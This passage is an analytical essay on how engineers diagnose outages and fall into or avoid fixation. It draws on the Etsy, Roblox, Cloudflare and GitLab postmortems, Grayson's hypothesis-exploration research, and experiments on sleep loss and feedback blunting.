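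The last rule concerns how to make a change safely. Software companies run automated tests on new code before releasing it, which takes time. During the outage, the Etsy engineers relied mainly on each other's agreement before changing the live site, and twice they released a change without waiting for the tests to finish. After surveying 32 engineers about waiting for tests, Allspaw concluded that the habit was not peculiar to this outage. One engineer said the decision depended on the scope of the outage and of the change. Returning to an earlier version is fairly safe because that version has already run on the live site, whereas new code may break something elsewhere. When Reed asked his audience, about three-quarters said they normally tested before a release, but far fewer said they would wait for every test on a one-line settings change during an outage.

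A colleague can read one line in seconds and notice that it switches off the wrong thing. He is much less likely to notice that it breaks a distant part of the system, which the tests are meant to catch. He may also share the author's mistaken diagnosis and approve a change that does what they both intend but makes matters worse. In an interview on the podcast Resilience in Action, Allspaw describes everyday code review as expensive but valuable, because it helps an organisation cope with situations it did not foresee. A reviewer in an emergency probably relies on what he learned about the code in earlier, slower reviews.

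### How other teams widened and narrowed their search

In *Approaching Overload*, Grayson (2019) studied four outages from the SNAFUcatchers consortium. In the chat logs from each postmortem, she marked events, new hypotheses, interventions, changes in how people understood the system, and the stance they took. She then charted each outage, with hypotheses at the top, warning signs in the middle and interventions at the bottom. A line across the chart separated ideas the team had only proposed from ideas it had acted on.

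Grayson's article *Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response* (2019) describes two of the four in detail. In one, an on-call engineer was working before dawn on a website, a search service and several other systems that had all slowed down at once. The responders first switched to a second group of servers, which did not help. Half an hour in, some blamed memcache, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, and others blamed the network. Then a network engineer with access to measurements the others couldn't see rejected the memcache theory and reported that traffic between the company's two data centres was unusually high.

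About an hour in, after the errors had stopped on their own, someone remembered that the company had begun sending backups from each data centre to the other earlier that week. The backups ran weekly, so the change did no harm until the first one started and filled the connection between the data centres. The cause was a recent change after all, but it came days before the symptoms, so an engineer who looked only at the previous hour would have missed it.

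In the other outage, requests vanished before reaching the servers. Someone recalled a recent rule that diverted a little traffic to machines under test, and the team removed those machines early on, but the errors continued. A network engineer then found an old, forgotten rule on the same equipment and removed both rules, and the errors stopped. The responders concluded that the new rule had reactivated the old one, which was sending requests to a machine that no longer existed, but they could not agree on how. Because they had removed both rules at once, they were in much the same position as the ticket shop's engineer.

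In both cases a team widened its search when an intervention failed or when someone with different knowledge joined. People still proposed other hypotheses after acting on one, and ideas they had dropped sometimes helped them find a better one. This is encouraging for anyone worried about fixation, because the responders treated an action as a test and were willing to accept its result.

Responders narrowed their search for several reasons, only some of them good. The network engineer's traffic measurements were a good reason, because they fitted one theory much better than the other. Alerts drew attention to whichever component had raised them, which in a connected system may be far from the fault. People who could not see the network's measurements concentrated on the parts they could see. Grayson found that responders also favoured recent changes as explanations, even when the evidence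 may have supported something else. This is the clearest sign in either study that Allspaw's first rule misled people, although readers could disagree about how strong the other evidence was.

Grayson used chat logs, which show only what people wrote to each other, and supplemented them with interviews. She did not have the computers' own logs, which she named as a weakness. She also proposed that a person or a software tool could watch a team's hypotheses and prompt the team to think more broadly, but left testing that idea to future research.

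### Skill or bias

Researchers disagree about how much to trust shortcuts like these. One school, naturalistic decision making, studies experienced people at their real work and explains their fast judgments as recognition. A fire commander who has attended many fires sees that this one resembles some of them and knows what to do without comparing options. Reed draws on Klein and Hoffman, who held that experts think with the same mechanisms as beginners but can recognise far more situations. This lets them notice atypical situations, where a familiar response becomes dangerous.

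Defenders of this view can point out that Etsy's engineers never had time for a complete search. If they had given equal attention to every part of the system, they might still have been looking that evening. Reed gives the example of Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled both engines. He started the aircraft's auxiliary power unit almost at once, though it came well down the emergency checklist, because the controls needed electricity that the engines no longer supplied. Following the checklist in order would have been more dangerous, even though it would have looked more careful. Reed admits that investigators might have asked about this decision in a different tone if people had died.

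Experts do not necessarily overlook surprises or explain them away. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn observed scientists discussing data in informal sessions and found that they paid more attention to anomalies than to expected results, sometimes for a considerable time. But these scientists had no outage to end, so they had time to look into the anomalies.

Researchers on cognitive bias study how similar shortcuts go wrong. One shortcut that the thesis takes from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, according to Colyer, is availability, which means choosing whatever comes to mind most easily. Common faults come to mind easily, but so do recent and painful ones. Responders will therefore predictably look too often for last month's outage and for the worst one of their careers, and too seldom for faults that are common but dull. On this reading, Bob was lucky, because his theory came from an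 old bad experience and he held it before he had any evidence from that afternoon.

The bias researcher only has to claim that experts tend to err in a known direction, even if they are usually right. Someone can then design a remedy for that error, such as a list of common but unmemorable faults. Telling responders to trust their experience would not correct the error.

Much of the disagreement is about whether past outages are a good guide to the next one, and whether responders find out when they were wrong. Reed notes that the best-known research on deliberate practice studied chess, music and sport, where the rules hardly change. He thinks technology is stable enough for expertise to grow in the same way. That may be true of network protocols, but it is less clear for a company's own software, where knowing about an old fault helps only while the code that caused it is still in use.

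Responders restore service first, so they will also learn many false lessons from outages unless somebody later works out the cause. If nobody had looked into the ticket shop's outage afterwards, the shop's engineer would have gone on blaming the discount and become more confident and less accurate.

Allspaw did not try to settle the dispute. Both schools agree that people use shortcuts under uncertainty, and whether to call these heuristics or skilled intuition mattered little for his purposes. His evidence does count against the crudest version of the bias account, in which people stop looking once an idea feels right. The engineers looked for evidence for or against every hypothesis they stated, and the team moved on from the featured shop within 12 minutes of discussing it. This was not fixation by the definition used for the reactor crews. Neither was Bob's persistence, because the evidence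 increasingly favoured his view.

We cannot tell from the Etsy records whether the engineers checked their guesses in a sensible order. Alice was wrong to suspect Varnish that day, but it was the right place to start if it had caused six of the previous ten slowdowns. If it had caused only one, and she thought of it because it was recent, it was the wrong place to start and would have been even if her guess had turned out to be correct. A researcher could find out which is more typical by recording responders' first guesses over perhaps a hundred outages and comparing them with how often each kind of fault occurred. The bias account would be right about this work if recent and painful faults were over-represented among the guesses, but if the guesses roughly followed the true frequencies, the engineers would deserve more credit than that account gives them.

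### One company and one afternoon

Allspaw began the degree while working at Etsy, and he was the company's chief technology officer before he left. Reed describes the engineers as one of Allspaw's teams. His position gave him access to logs that an outside researcher might never have seen, and he could follow the technical discussion. But the engineers were explaining their thinking to a senior figure in their own company, which may have made some of them reluctant to admit that they had been lost. The time-stamped records limit how much anyone could make the diagnosis sound more orderly than it was, though they don't show guesses that people kept to themselves.

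Grayson's four outages add only limited independent evidence. Etsy belonged to the SNAFUcatchers consortium that supplied them, and she removed the companies' names, so readers cannot tell whether any of them happened at Etsy. She cites Allspaw's thesis and analysed the chat logs with software from Adaptive Capacity Labs, a company he co-founded. She also chose outages that involved overload and difficult diagnosis, so they do not represent ordinary on-call work.

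The Etsy outage was also a fairly easy test. It happened in the early afternoon, when the team that owned the homepage was already gathered in one room. Customers could still see items for sale. The engineers already had a switch for the failing part, and useful evidence appeared in the logs within 15 minutes. The same four rules might help much less when a team's first theory fails after several hours, with the whole service down and no informative error message.

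## Wrong diagnoses at Roblox in 2021 and Cloudflare in 2025

Etsy's engineers found the cause of their outage in half an hour. In October 2021, engineers at Roblox, an online games platform with about 50 million daily players, took about 50 hours to find the cause of theirs, and several of their attempted repairs failed in that time. A run of failed repairs could be a sign of fixation or of orderly elimination, in which responders act on a plausible diagnosis, drop it when the result contradicts it, and try the next. To tell which it was, we have to ask what the responders should have learned from each result and whether they changed course because of it.

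### Seventy-three hours at Roblox

Roblox published its account two and a half months after the outage. Sturman, Delap and Ross, in *Roblox Return to Service 10/28-10/31 2021*, explain that the company ran hundreds of internal services on more than 18,000 servers. The services found one another through Consul, a directory made by HashiCorp. Ten machines ran Consul. One of them, the leader, handled every change to the directory and copied it to four others. The remaining five held read-only copies.

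Writing a change to the directory normally took less than 300 milliseconds, but on the afternoon of 28 October the median write took 2 seconds. When Consul slowed down, services could not find each other. Engineers could not start new services either, because the software that starts programs and the software that stores passwords also relied on Consul. HashiCorp's staff joined the response early, and the two companies worked as one team from then on.

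| Pacific time | Suspected cause and evidence | Action | Result | How the team used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 Oct, from 13:37 | Slow hardware: one Consul server was unusually busy and writes were slow | Replaced one server | Writes stayed slow, and by 16:35 half the players had gone | Suspected traffic instead |
| 28 Oct, 16:35 to 19:00 | Too much traffic for the servers | Moved most of Consul to machines with twice the processor cores and faster disks | Median write still about 2 seconds | Turned from the machines to the stored data |
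| 29 Oct, 02:00 to 04:00 | Possibly bad stored data: the leader kept falling out of step with the other machines | Shut Consul down and restored a snapshot from the start of the outage | Healthy at first, then slow once services reconnected | Concluded that something about the load mattered |
| 29 Oct, 04:00 to 30 Oct, 02:00 | Thousands of programs reconnecting at once | Cut all non-essential use of Consul, then brought it back gradually | Healthy at first, then slow again under a much smaller load | Began to examine Consul's own workings |
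| 30 Oct, 02:00 to 12:00 | The larger servers: logs showed writes blocked for long periods | Went back to the smaller size | No improvement | Looked for the code that was blocking the writes |
| 30 Oct, 12:00 to 15:51 | Streaming, a recently enabled Consul feature: measurements linked its code to the blocking | Turned it off everywhere | Median write back to 300 milliseconds | Moved on to the slow leaders that remained |

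Players had to wait another day. The engineers rebuilt the caches, which hold copies of frequently used data, and then let players back in, roughly 10 percent at a time, until 16:45 on 31 October. The snapshot used in one failed repair had probably left incorrect scheduling data behind, which the engineers had to correct before the caches would start properly.

### Why more powerful servers did not help

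Streaming was meant to save processor time and network capacity by changing how Consul sent updates to the services that needed them. It was more efficient overall, but it used fewer channels, the queues that parts of a program use to pass data to each other. When Consul handled very many reads and writes at once, they competed for a single channel and the writes had to wait, a delay that adding capacity elsewhere couldn't fix.

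The measurements also showed processor cores spending most of their time in spin locks. A core waiting in a spin lock repeatedly checks whether the lock is free, so it stays busy without getting any work done. This helps explain why the traffic theory was believable, since a server whose cores are all waiting looks much like one with too much work.

The larger machines had 128 cores on two processor chips, and each chip had its own memory. A core takes longer to reach memory attached to the other chip, so sharing data between the chips is slow. Roblox had made more cores compete for the same channel and made it slower for them to take turns.

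This explanation came from HashiCorp and fits the design of the machines, but the published figures don't show how much harm the new servers did. The median write took about 2 seconds both before and after the move, and returning to 64 cores did not help. Sturman and colleagues are suitably cautious in one passage, writing that the faster hardware "potentially hurt stability".

### What a failed repair can show

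A failed repair is evidence against a diagnosis if the repair should have worked had the diagnosis been right. If slow disks had been delaying the writes, new machines with faster disks should have brought the delay back towards 300 milliseconds. When it stayed at 2 seconds, the team had strong evidence that slow disks were not the cause. Replacing a single server had been a weaker test because the slow machine could have been one of the other nine.

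Restoring Consul from an older snapshot was a better experiment. Before restarting Consul, the engineers blocked the other services from reaching it. Consul ran well until they removed the block, then slowed down again. So the older data had not fixed the problem, and Roblox's own services could bring it back with no players online. In the next attempt, a much smaller load also brought it back, which meant the number of requests alone did not explain the slowdown.

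A failed repair can also lead a team to rule out the real cause. The new servers differed from the old ones in condition and also had more cores. If the old machines had been faulty, the extra cores might have cancelled out the benefit of replacing them, and the team would have ruled out hardware by mistake.

A second fault, in the open-source storage library BoltDB, created a similar danger. Consul used BoltDB to keep a log of recent changes. BoltDB never shrank the log file. It kept a list of empty spaces to reuse, and it saved the whole list again whenever Consul added to the log. By then the list had nearly a million entries, so to store 16 kilobytes of new data, BoltDB also wrote a 7.8-megabyte list, almost 500 times as much.

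Some machines were therefore still slow as leaders after the team turned streaming off. If one of them had been leader at 15:51 on 30 October, writes might have stayed slow, and the engineers might have concluded that streaming was not a cause. During the outage, they noticed that Consul stayed healthy as long as certain machines were not leader, and they stopped those machines from remaining leader. HashiCorp found the reason, the BoltDB fault, in the days after the outage.

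### Fixation or elimination at Roblox

Most of the timeline supports the view that the team worked by elimination. It revised its theory after every failed repair and was willing to suspect its own earlier decision to install larger servers. A fixated team would have responded to the failure of those servers by ordering even larger ones. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, describes the search as "tens of hours of trial and error", which slightly understates the search, because several of the trials ruled something out.

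The strongest objection came from yashap, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, who found it odd that nobody seemed to have tried undoing recent changes to Consul. At 14:00 on 27 October, almost exactly a day before the trouble began, Roblox had enabled streaming on the service that routes its traffic and increased the number of machines running that service by half. Engineers at Google and Etsy both looked early for a recent change.

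The engineers had reasons to trust streaming. Roblox had been enabling it on one service after another for months, HashiCorp had tested it at a similar scale, and it had run at the new level for a day without trouble. But streaming could still be worth testing early even if they thought another cause was more likely. If responders can test only one cause at a time, they should start with the one that has the highest chance of being right for each hour the test takes.

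At Roblox, preparing to cut back the use of Consul took 12 hours, while finding and turning off streaming took less than 4. If the team gave its theory about reconnecting programs an even chance of being right, testing streaming first would have saved time on average as long as streaming had more than a one-in-six chance of being the cause. This calculation favors the team's choice, because it leaves out the further 10 hours that the test of the reconnection theory ran before it failed. Still, the engineers did not know these durations at the time, and they may well have put streaming's chances below one in six. yashap also concedes that it is easy to criticize from outside.

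The measurements that persuaded the team to return to smaller servers had already linked most of the waiting to the streaming code, which troubles me more than the missing rollback.

The team changed the number of cores and left the feature running. A profile of a busy server lists many pieces of code, and Sturman and colleagues captioned this one after they knew the answer, so the clue may have been much less obvious that morning. But the engineers had the evidence on their screens, and the case for fixation is strongest at this point in the timeline.

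In all its theories from the first 36 hours, the team also assumed that something outside Consul's own code was harming it, such as a bad machine, too much traffic or damaged data. Each failed repair counted against one of these theories, but none tested the assumption directly. This resembles the "everything but this" pattern, in which people go through many ideas without reaching the right one. HashiCorp's engineers knew Consul best, but they had joined near the start and worked through the same theories as everyone else, so they were no longer newcomers by the second night.

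On balance, the team eliminated causes methodically but in a poor order. That judgment depends on an account written afterwards, which numbers the attempts neatly and mentions no disagreements. The account also leaves a gap of seven hours between the failure of the larger servers at 19:00 and the decision to restore the snapshot at 02:00. The case for fixation would be stronger if the engineers spent those hours adjusting the new servers, hoping they would recover.

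### Cloudflare's suspected attack

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out hostile traffic. On 18 November 2025 it began returning error pages. ChatGPT and the social network X were among the services that went down, Computer Weekly reported in *Cloudflare outage disrupts public web services*. In its postmortem, Cloudflare (2025) dates the first errors on customers' traffic to 11:28 UTC. Its responders at first suspected a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a service with requests.

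The whole network kept recovering for a while and then failing again. This is unusual for an internal fault, which normally persists until someone repairs it, but an attacker can stop and start at will.

Responders also worried in their chat that the outage was part of the recent large attacks by Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices. Two weeks earlier, Krebs on Security (2025) had reported that domains linked to Aisuru were outranking Amazon and Google in Cloudflare's public ranking of popular domains. SC Media (2025) adds that Cloudflare had recently fended off some very large attacks, so a reprisal seemed plausible.

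Then Cloudflare's status page, where it tells customers about outages, also went down. Another company hosted the page, and it did not depend on Cloudflare's network. Some responders took its failure as a sign that someone was attacking both. Cloudflare calls the failure a coincidence, but in the forum discussion Hacker News' *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025 post mortem* (2025), chief executive Matthew Prince wrote that the company did not know the cause but suspected a surge of visitors. If so, it was not entirely a coincidence, because the outage brought down the page by sending people there to find out what was wrong. A large outage with any cause could do that, so the failed page was poor evidence of an attack.

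The real cause was a change to database permissions at 11:05. Every five minutes, a database query produced a file that helped Cloudflare's software distinguish people from bots. After the change, the query listed many entries twice. The software had room for 200 entries and normally used about 60. The new file had more than 200, so the program that handled customers' traffic crashed when it loaded the file.

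Cloudflare was gradually changing the permissions on its database machines. The network failed when the query ran on a machine with the new permissions and produced a bad file, and recovered when the query ran on an unchanged machine and produced a good one. Once all the machines had the new permissions, every file was bad and the errors became constant.

The symptoms also varied by customer. Customers on the newer version of the traffic software got errors. The older version returned no errors but rated every visitor as a bot, so sites that blocked bots turned away real people.

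### How long the attack theory lasted

Cloudflare doesn't say when its responders abandoned the attack theory. By 13:37, about two hours after they had started investigating, they were confident that the bot file was the trigger. According to the status updates in IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2025), Cloudflare announced at 13:04 that it had disabled WARP in London, and at 13:13 that it had switched it back on. WARP is an app that sends people's internet traffic through Cloudflare's network, and the decision to disable it suggests that some responders held the attack theory for most of those two hours.

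Cloudflare's postmortem does not mention this action. On Hacker News, someone writing from Cloudflare's side replied to a question about it that responders had mistaken the errors in London for attack traffic arriving through WARP. The errors had appeared in London first because of how the bad file spread and because it was working hours there. Acting on the wrong diagnosis, responders cut off WARP users in London for about nine minutes. The attack theory lasted between an hour and a half and two hours.

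At 13:05, before anyone was sure of the cause, the team reduced the errors by having two affected services bypass the current traffic software. Most traffic was flowing again at 14:30, almost an hour after the correct diagnosis. Prince explained that the company had no ready way to put a good file into the system and then had to restart programs on a large number of machines.

Between 11:32 and 13:05, Cloudflare's responders tried redirecting traffic and limiting some accounts, but neither ended the outage. Each failed repair at Roblox had given a fairly clear result, whereas Cloudflare's network was recovering and failing by itself, so a useless action could seem to work. If half the files were bad at some point in the rollout, a responder who limited an account during a failure would have had a 50% chance of seeing the errors stop at the next file, whether or not the account had anything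 to do with them.

The crashing program produced some evidence against an attack, an error message showing that it had failed while handling an unexpected value. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025) calls the message sparse but notes that it identified the kind of call that had failed. Cloudflare does not report when anyone read it. Entropic Thoughts' *Questions for Cloudflare* asks whether the company's debugging tools had been sending their results somewhere nobody looked. The published timeline is consistent with responders seeing the message at 11:40 and dismissing it, which would be fixation, but also with them first seeing it at 13:20 and quickly changing their minds.

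### What made the wrong diagnoses credible

Both teams began with an explanation that had often been right before. Hardware faults are common among Roblox's 18,000 servers, and Cloudflare regularly absorbs attacks. Alice suspected Varnish at Etsy for the same reason. Consul's server really was busy and Cloudflare's network really was failing intermittently, but each symptom had a different cause that nobody had seen before.

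The failures also disabled some of the tools that engineers could have used to correct these beliefs. Roblox's monitoring relied on Consul, so its engineers lost measurements they needed to diagnose Consul. They could see that writes were slow long before they could see what was blocking them. Roblox has since separated its monitoring from Consul.

Cloudflare's engineers used the company's own security products to reach their internal tools. When the network failed, they lost some of that access, and only a few people could use the emergency routes. InfoQ (2026) reports that circular dependencies of this kind slowed Cloudflare's response. In May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had built backup access to 18 important services and had rehearsed using it with more than 200 staff. This should help responders check a diagnosis sooner, though it would not have made the errors less confusing.

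In both outages, the responders had trouble connecting the change to its effects. The connection was direct at Roblox, where a new Consul feature had slowed Consul, but the feature had worked for a full day first. At Cloudflare, the first errors came only 23 minutes after the change. But the change was to database permissions, and the errors appeared in software that handles web traffic, which was linked to the database by an automatically generated file. The attack theory also gave responders less reason to look for a recent change, because an attacker can strike a system that nobody has changed. A list of all changes in the previous hour would have included Cloudflare's cause but not Roblox's, and extending it to two days to include both would have added many unrelated changes.

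## A late-night deletion at GitLab, and experiments on sleep loss

Postmortems seldom mention whether the responders were tired. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, is a partial exception. On 31 January 2017 one of its engineers deleted most of the company's main database while trying to repair a spare copy. During the recovery the engineers wrote in their notes, which they later made public, that he had meant to stop work earlier because it was getting late. *Database Incident* (zph, 2017) is a copy of those notes that a user of the code-sharing site GitHub saved while the recovery was still going on. GitLab's formal account, *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), followed ten days later.

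### How GitLab lost its database

GitLab.com kept its records of projects, comments and user accounts in a database on one server, the primary. A second server, the secondary, received a copy of every change through a process called replication and could take over if the primary failed.

That afternoon, an engineer identified in the notes as YP was preparing to test software that would spread the load over several database servers. He wanted recent data, so at about 17:20 UTC he copied the live database by hand instead of waiting for the automatic copy at 01:00.

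During the evening, the load on the database rose until many users could not post comments. The engineers suspected spammers and spent several hours blocking addresses and removing accounts. They later found out that part of the load came from a job deleting the data of a GitLab employee, whom a troll had reported for abuse. By the time the load fell, the secondary was about 4 gigabytes behind, and the primary had already discarded the records the secondary needed to catch up. The engineers had to empty the secondary and copy the whole database to it again.

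The copying program hung without giving a useful message. After a few tries it reported that the primary allowed too few connections for copying, so YP raised that limit from 3 to 32. The database then failed to restart because a separate limit on all connections was too high. That limit had been 8,000 for almost a year without causing trouble. He cut it to 2,000 and the database started, but the copying program hung again. One of the engineers examined the program with a diagnostic tool and learned only that it was waiting for something.

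The program was working normally. A colleague who had not been around that evening later explained that it waits silently until the primary starts sending data. Neither GitLab's own instructions nor the program's official documentation made this clear.

YP suspected that the earlier attempts had left files in the secondary's data directory and that the program would not start until the directory was empty. He decided to delete the directory, but he ran the command on the primary. He noticed after a second or two and stopped the deletion at 23:27. About 4.5 of some 310 gigabytes were left.

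The engineers then discovered that their backups had stopped working long before the deletion. The program that was supposed to back up the database every 24 hours was the wrong version for it and failed with an error each time. The error reports were sent by email, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked a required signature. Nobody had switched on the cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers. The secondary database could not take over because the engineers had emptied it.

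The best remaining copy was the one YP had made for his test. It sat on slow disks, and copying it back took about 18 hours. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes, which affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. Without YP's copy, it would have lost almost a full day of changes.

YP made a wrong diagnosis and then a slip in carrying out his plan. He caught the slip himself within seconds, as Woods found reactor crews often did, but by then 300 gigabytes had been deleted and there was little left to rescue. The diagnosis was harder for him to correct. One clue against it was that the copying program had printed no error, as it normally does when it finds leftover files. But he had no way of knowing that it was normal for the program to print nothing. He had also changed his explanation several times that evening as his repairs failed, so this is at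 most a weak case of fixation.

### What the notes show about tiredness

The engineers described the second time the copying program hung, then wrote, "At this point frustration begins to kick in," according to the notes that zph saved. They added that YP had said earlier that he was going to sign off, at about 23:00 his time, but stayed because the replication problems suddenly appeared. In their list of things to fix afterwards, they blamed much of the frustration on the connection limit, which had worked for a long time but then stopped the database from restarting.

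The rest of the timeline is in UTC, and the engineers did not record where YP was. If his clock was one hour ahead, as in much of western Europe, he deleted the data just before 00:30. He had started on the test setup at 16:00 or 17:00 UTC, so by then he had been working on databases for about seven hours.

The engineers wrote this within hours of the deletion, while they still remembered how the evening had felt. But someone who has just destroyed a database will look back for whatever unsettled him, and the same person might never have mentioned his frustration if the copy had started at 23:20.

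GitLab's formal postmortem left out the late hour and the frustration. The company asked "why?" five times in a row, working back from the deletion through the stalled replication to the troll's report, but it did not ask why the engineer had chosen the wrong server. Its planned remedies included a command prompt that shows more clearly which machine an engineer is using, hourly snapshots, and monitoring of the backups. These would help whether or not anyone was tired, which is a good reason to adopt them, but it also means their success would not show how much tiredness had contributed.

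Nobody measured YP's alertness or recorded how he had slept the night before. The servers' names, db1 and db2, differed by a single digit, and a rested engineer switching between two nearly identical windows could have made the same mistake. The late hour could also have contributed to the deletion without tiring anyone, because fewer people were around to help. The colleague who knew that the program waits without printing anything might have prevented the deletion by telling him.

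We can't tell from one evening how much tiredness contributed, because we would need to know how often rested and tired engineers make this slip in the same conditions. Experiments on sleep loss can at least show what tiredness does to people, and they point to several separate effects, some of which could not have been present at GitLab.

### Lapses of attention

The best-established effect of sleep loss is the lapse, a moment when a person fails to respond to something in front of them. Researchers measure lapses with the psychomotor vigilance test, in which a person watches a blank screen for ten minutes and presses a key whenever a symbol appears, usually within half a second. People short of sleep miss more symbols and react more slowly because very short sleep-like episodes interrupt their attention. *Need for Sleep* (Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues, 2018) used the test in a study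 of programmers.

Fucci and colleagues also describe a much larger study by Althoff and others, which compared the sleep records of more than 31,000 people with how fast they typed and clicked in a search engine. After one night of less than six hours' sleep, people reacted up to 4 percent more slowly. After two such nights in a row, they could take up to six days to recover fully.

A 4 percent delay would hardly matter in an outage that lasts an hour. But an average can hide an occasional long lapse, and one lapse is enough to cause a mistake if it comes while the engineer is choosing which window to type in. A lapse best fits YP's slip, since he knew which server he wanted to clear and typed the right command for it, but that is far from showing that one occurred.

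### Learning that something has stopped working

In most outages, feedback is less clear than it is when an engineer deletes the wrong directory. She might restart a server, see the errors return half an hour later, and have to work out what that means for her theory of the cause. In *Feedback Blunting* (2015), Paul Whitney, John Hinson and colleagues at Washington State University tested whether sleep loss impairs this kind of learning.

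Researchers brought 26 healthy adults into a laboratory for six days and nights and chose 13 at random to stay awake for 62 hours, while the other 13 slept. In the test, numbers appeared one at a time, and each person had less than a second to respond or hold back. Responding to some numbers earned pretend money and responding to others lost it, and people had to learn which by trial and error. Then the researchers switched the winning and losing numbers without telling anyone.

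In *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, an article for the university, Ferguson reports that rested people caught on within 8 to 16 numbers. The sleep-deprived people had almost no success even after 40.

The researchers also measured the skin's electrical conductance, which rises briefly when something provokes an emotional reaction. It rose less after wins and losses in the people who had not slept. The team called this weaker response to the results of one's own choices "feedback blunting". Sleep loss did not significantly affect performance on a separate working memory test. It did cause lapses of attention, but these could not explain the failure to adjust to the new rule.

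Apparently the tired people could notice an error without learning much from it. Whitney's team suggested that a loss might matter less to a tired person, or that she might not connect it with the choice that caused it. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss*, a review, takes up the second explanation. It compares sleep-deprived people with people who have amnesia and finds that both groups have trouble linking a choice to its outcome, though both do fairly well at logical reasoning. A tired engineer might therefore explain correctly how a database works and still fail to learn from three restarts that did not help.

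The 2015 experiment is strong evidence for a narrow claim. The researchers assigned people at random and watched them continuously, but each group had only 13 people, and few engineers stay awake for 62 hours. The sleep-deprived people also had difficulty learning the original rule, so some of their apparent clinging to it may have been trouble learning any rule. Hans Van Dongen, who worked on the study, told Ferguson that a sleep-deprived person's brain "simply can't process feedback". In their paper, the team suggested only that an error may register but have less effect.

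Some of the same researchers then studied a shorter period without sleep in *Sleep Deprivation Diminishes Attentional Control Effectiveness and Impairs Flexible Adaptation* (Whitney, Hinson and colleagues, 2017). They tested 34 people who had been awake for 31.5 hours and 15 who were rested. Participants saw pairs of letters and had to click the left button for the target pair, an A followed by an X, and the right button for any other pair. After 160 pairs, the researchers told them that the target was now a B followed by a Y.

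The sleep-deprived people recognised the new target 85 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for the rested people. They also treated the old target as current 11 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for the rested group. They had understood the new rule and mostly followed it, but they sometimes still applied the old one.

This failure is much smaller than the one in 2015, probably in part because people had been awake for less time. It may also have helped that the researchers told people about the change in 2017, while people in 2015 had to infer it from their losses. The tasks differed in other ways too, so we can't separate these explanations. If the announcement did help, a tired responder might benefit more from a colleague telling her that the plan has failed than from having to infer it from another graph.

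Whitney and colleagues also looked for evidence that poor updating isn't just a by-product of lapses. They grouped the sleep-deprived people by their version of a gene that affects dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. People with one version kept most of their ability to adapt to the new rule, but their attention declined like everyone else's. If lapses caused the inflexibility, attention and adaptability should have declined together. But splitting 34 people into three groups leaves few in each, and findings about single genes need repeating in larger samples.

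Other researchers give attention a larger role. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* found that people made poorer use of negative feedback after as little as 8 hours of sleep deprivation, and suggested that weaker attention might link sleep loss to riskier decisions.

### How well the finding holds up

*The effects of sleep deprivation on cognitive flexibility* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 studies of whether people who lack sleep find it harder to switch between rules. Eight found less flexibility, six found no significant change and two found an improvement. In the remaining study, obese teenagers became less flexible after short nights, while teenagers of healthy weight became slightly more flexible. The studies were small, with 7 to 66 people each.

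The closest thing to a repeat of the 2015 experiment was a trial by Honn and others, who also used a task where the rule reversed. They kept 11 people awake for 38 hours, compared them with 8 rested people, and again found that the tired group adapted less well. But Honn had also worked on the 2015 experiment, so the trial was hardly an independent check, and Sun and colleagues rated it as low in quality.

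Two French studies of hospital doctors are more relevant to on-call work, because the doctors lost sleep through their normal work. Both used a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning and people must work out the new one from being told "right" or "wrong". One compared 14 emergency doctors who had spent a night at home with 13 who had worked a 14-hour night shift and 13 who had worked for 24 hours. The other tested 51 doctors. Neither found a significant loss of flexibility, although the tired doctors in both studies thought more slowly and had poorer working memory. These groups were also small, so the studies could have missed a modest loss, but their results are hard to reconcile with a collapse like the one in 2015.

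Some of the results on the other side are also weaker than they look. Sun and colleagues counted a study of 50 trainee anaesthetists in Egypt as evidence of reduced flexibility after a 24-hour shift. The trainees took about 15 percent longer to join numbers and letters in alternating order, a task that requires switching. But their time to join plain numbers, which requires no switching, rose by about the same percentage, so this looks like general slowness. In one of the studies that found an improvement, 25 adults took a test after a normal night and again after a night without sleep, so they may have done better the second time because they had practised.

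Sun and colleagues conclude that total sleep deprivation consistently reduces flexibility and that the effect of losing part of a night's sleep is unclear. "Consistently" is too strong, because some of the people who did better, or no worse, had also gone a whole night without sleep. Feedback blunting is well supported after two nights without sleep and plausible after one. Researchers know much less about the effects of partial sleep loss, such as on an on-call engineer who slept from 23:00 to 02:30.

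Sleeping less may also change which results people respond to. In *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating*, researchers shortened people's sleep but didn't deprive them of it entirely. The tired people seemed to favor choices that had just been rewarded and to make less use of the longer history of results. An engineer who behaved like this would give too much weight to the immediate relief from a restart that helps for ten minutes, and too little to the failures that recur over hours.

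### From blunted feedback to fixation

Tiredness could cause fixation through feedback blunting. In another invented calculation, the ticket shop's engineer again starts out 80 percent confident that the discount is to blame, which is odds of 4 to 1 over a connection leak. She switches the discount off and restarts the servers, but the errors come back. She judges that this would happen 10 percent of the time if the discount was to blame and 60 percent of the time if a leak was, so it is six times as likely under the leak.

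If she is rested and takes full account of this result, the odds move from 4:1 to 4:6. Her confidence in the discount falls to 40 percent, and she starts looking for a leak.

Now suppose she is so tired that she gives the same result a quarter of the weight, treating it as only one and a half times as likely under the leak as under the discount. The odds become 4 to 1.5, so she is still 73 percent confident in the discount and restarts the servers again. If she underweights every later failure by the same amount, the leak becomes her leading theory only after the fourth failure, instead of the first. To an observer, she would appear stuck in the pattern De Keyser and Woods called "this and nothing else".

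The quarter is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much less weight a tired engineer gives a failed repair. It shows that a moderate loss of sensitivity can produce an error that looks like stubbornness. A rested engineer can make the same error for a different reason. She may have explained the failure away, perhaps by deciding that the restart did not complete, and would then need an argument against that explanation. A tired engineer may agree that the restart failed but give the failure too little weight. It might help her to decide in advance to drop the theory after two failed restarts, so that the decision does not depend on how much weight she gives each failure at the time.

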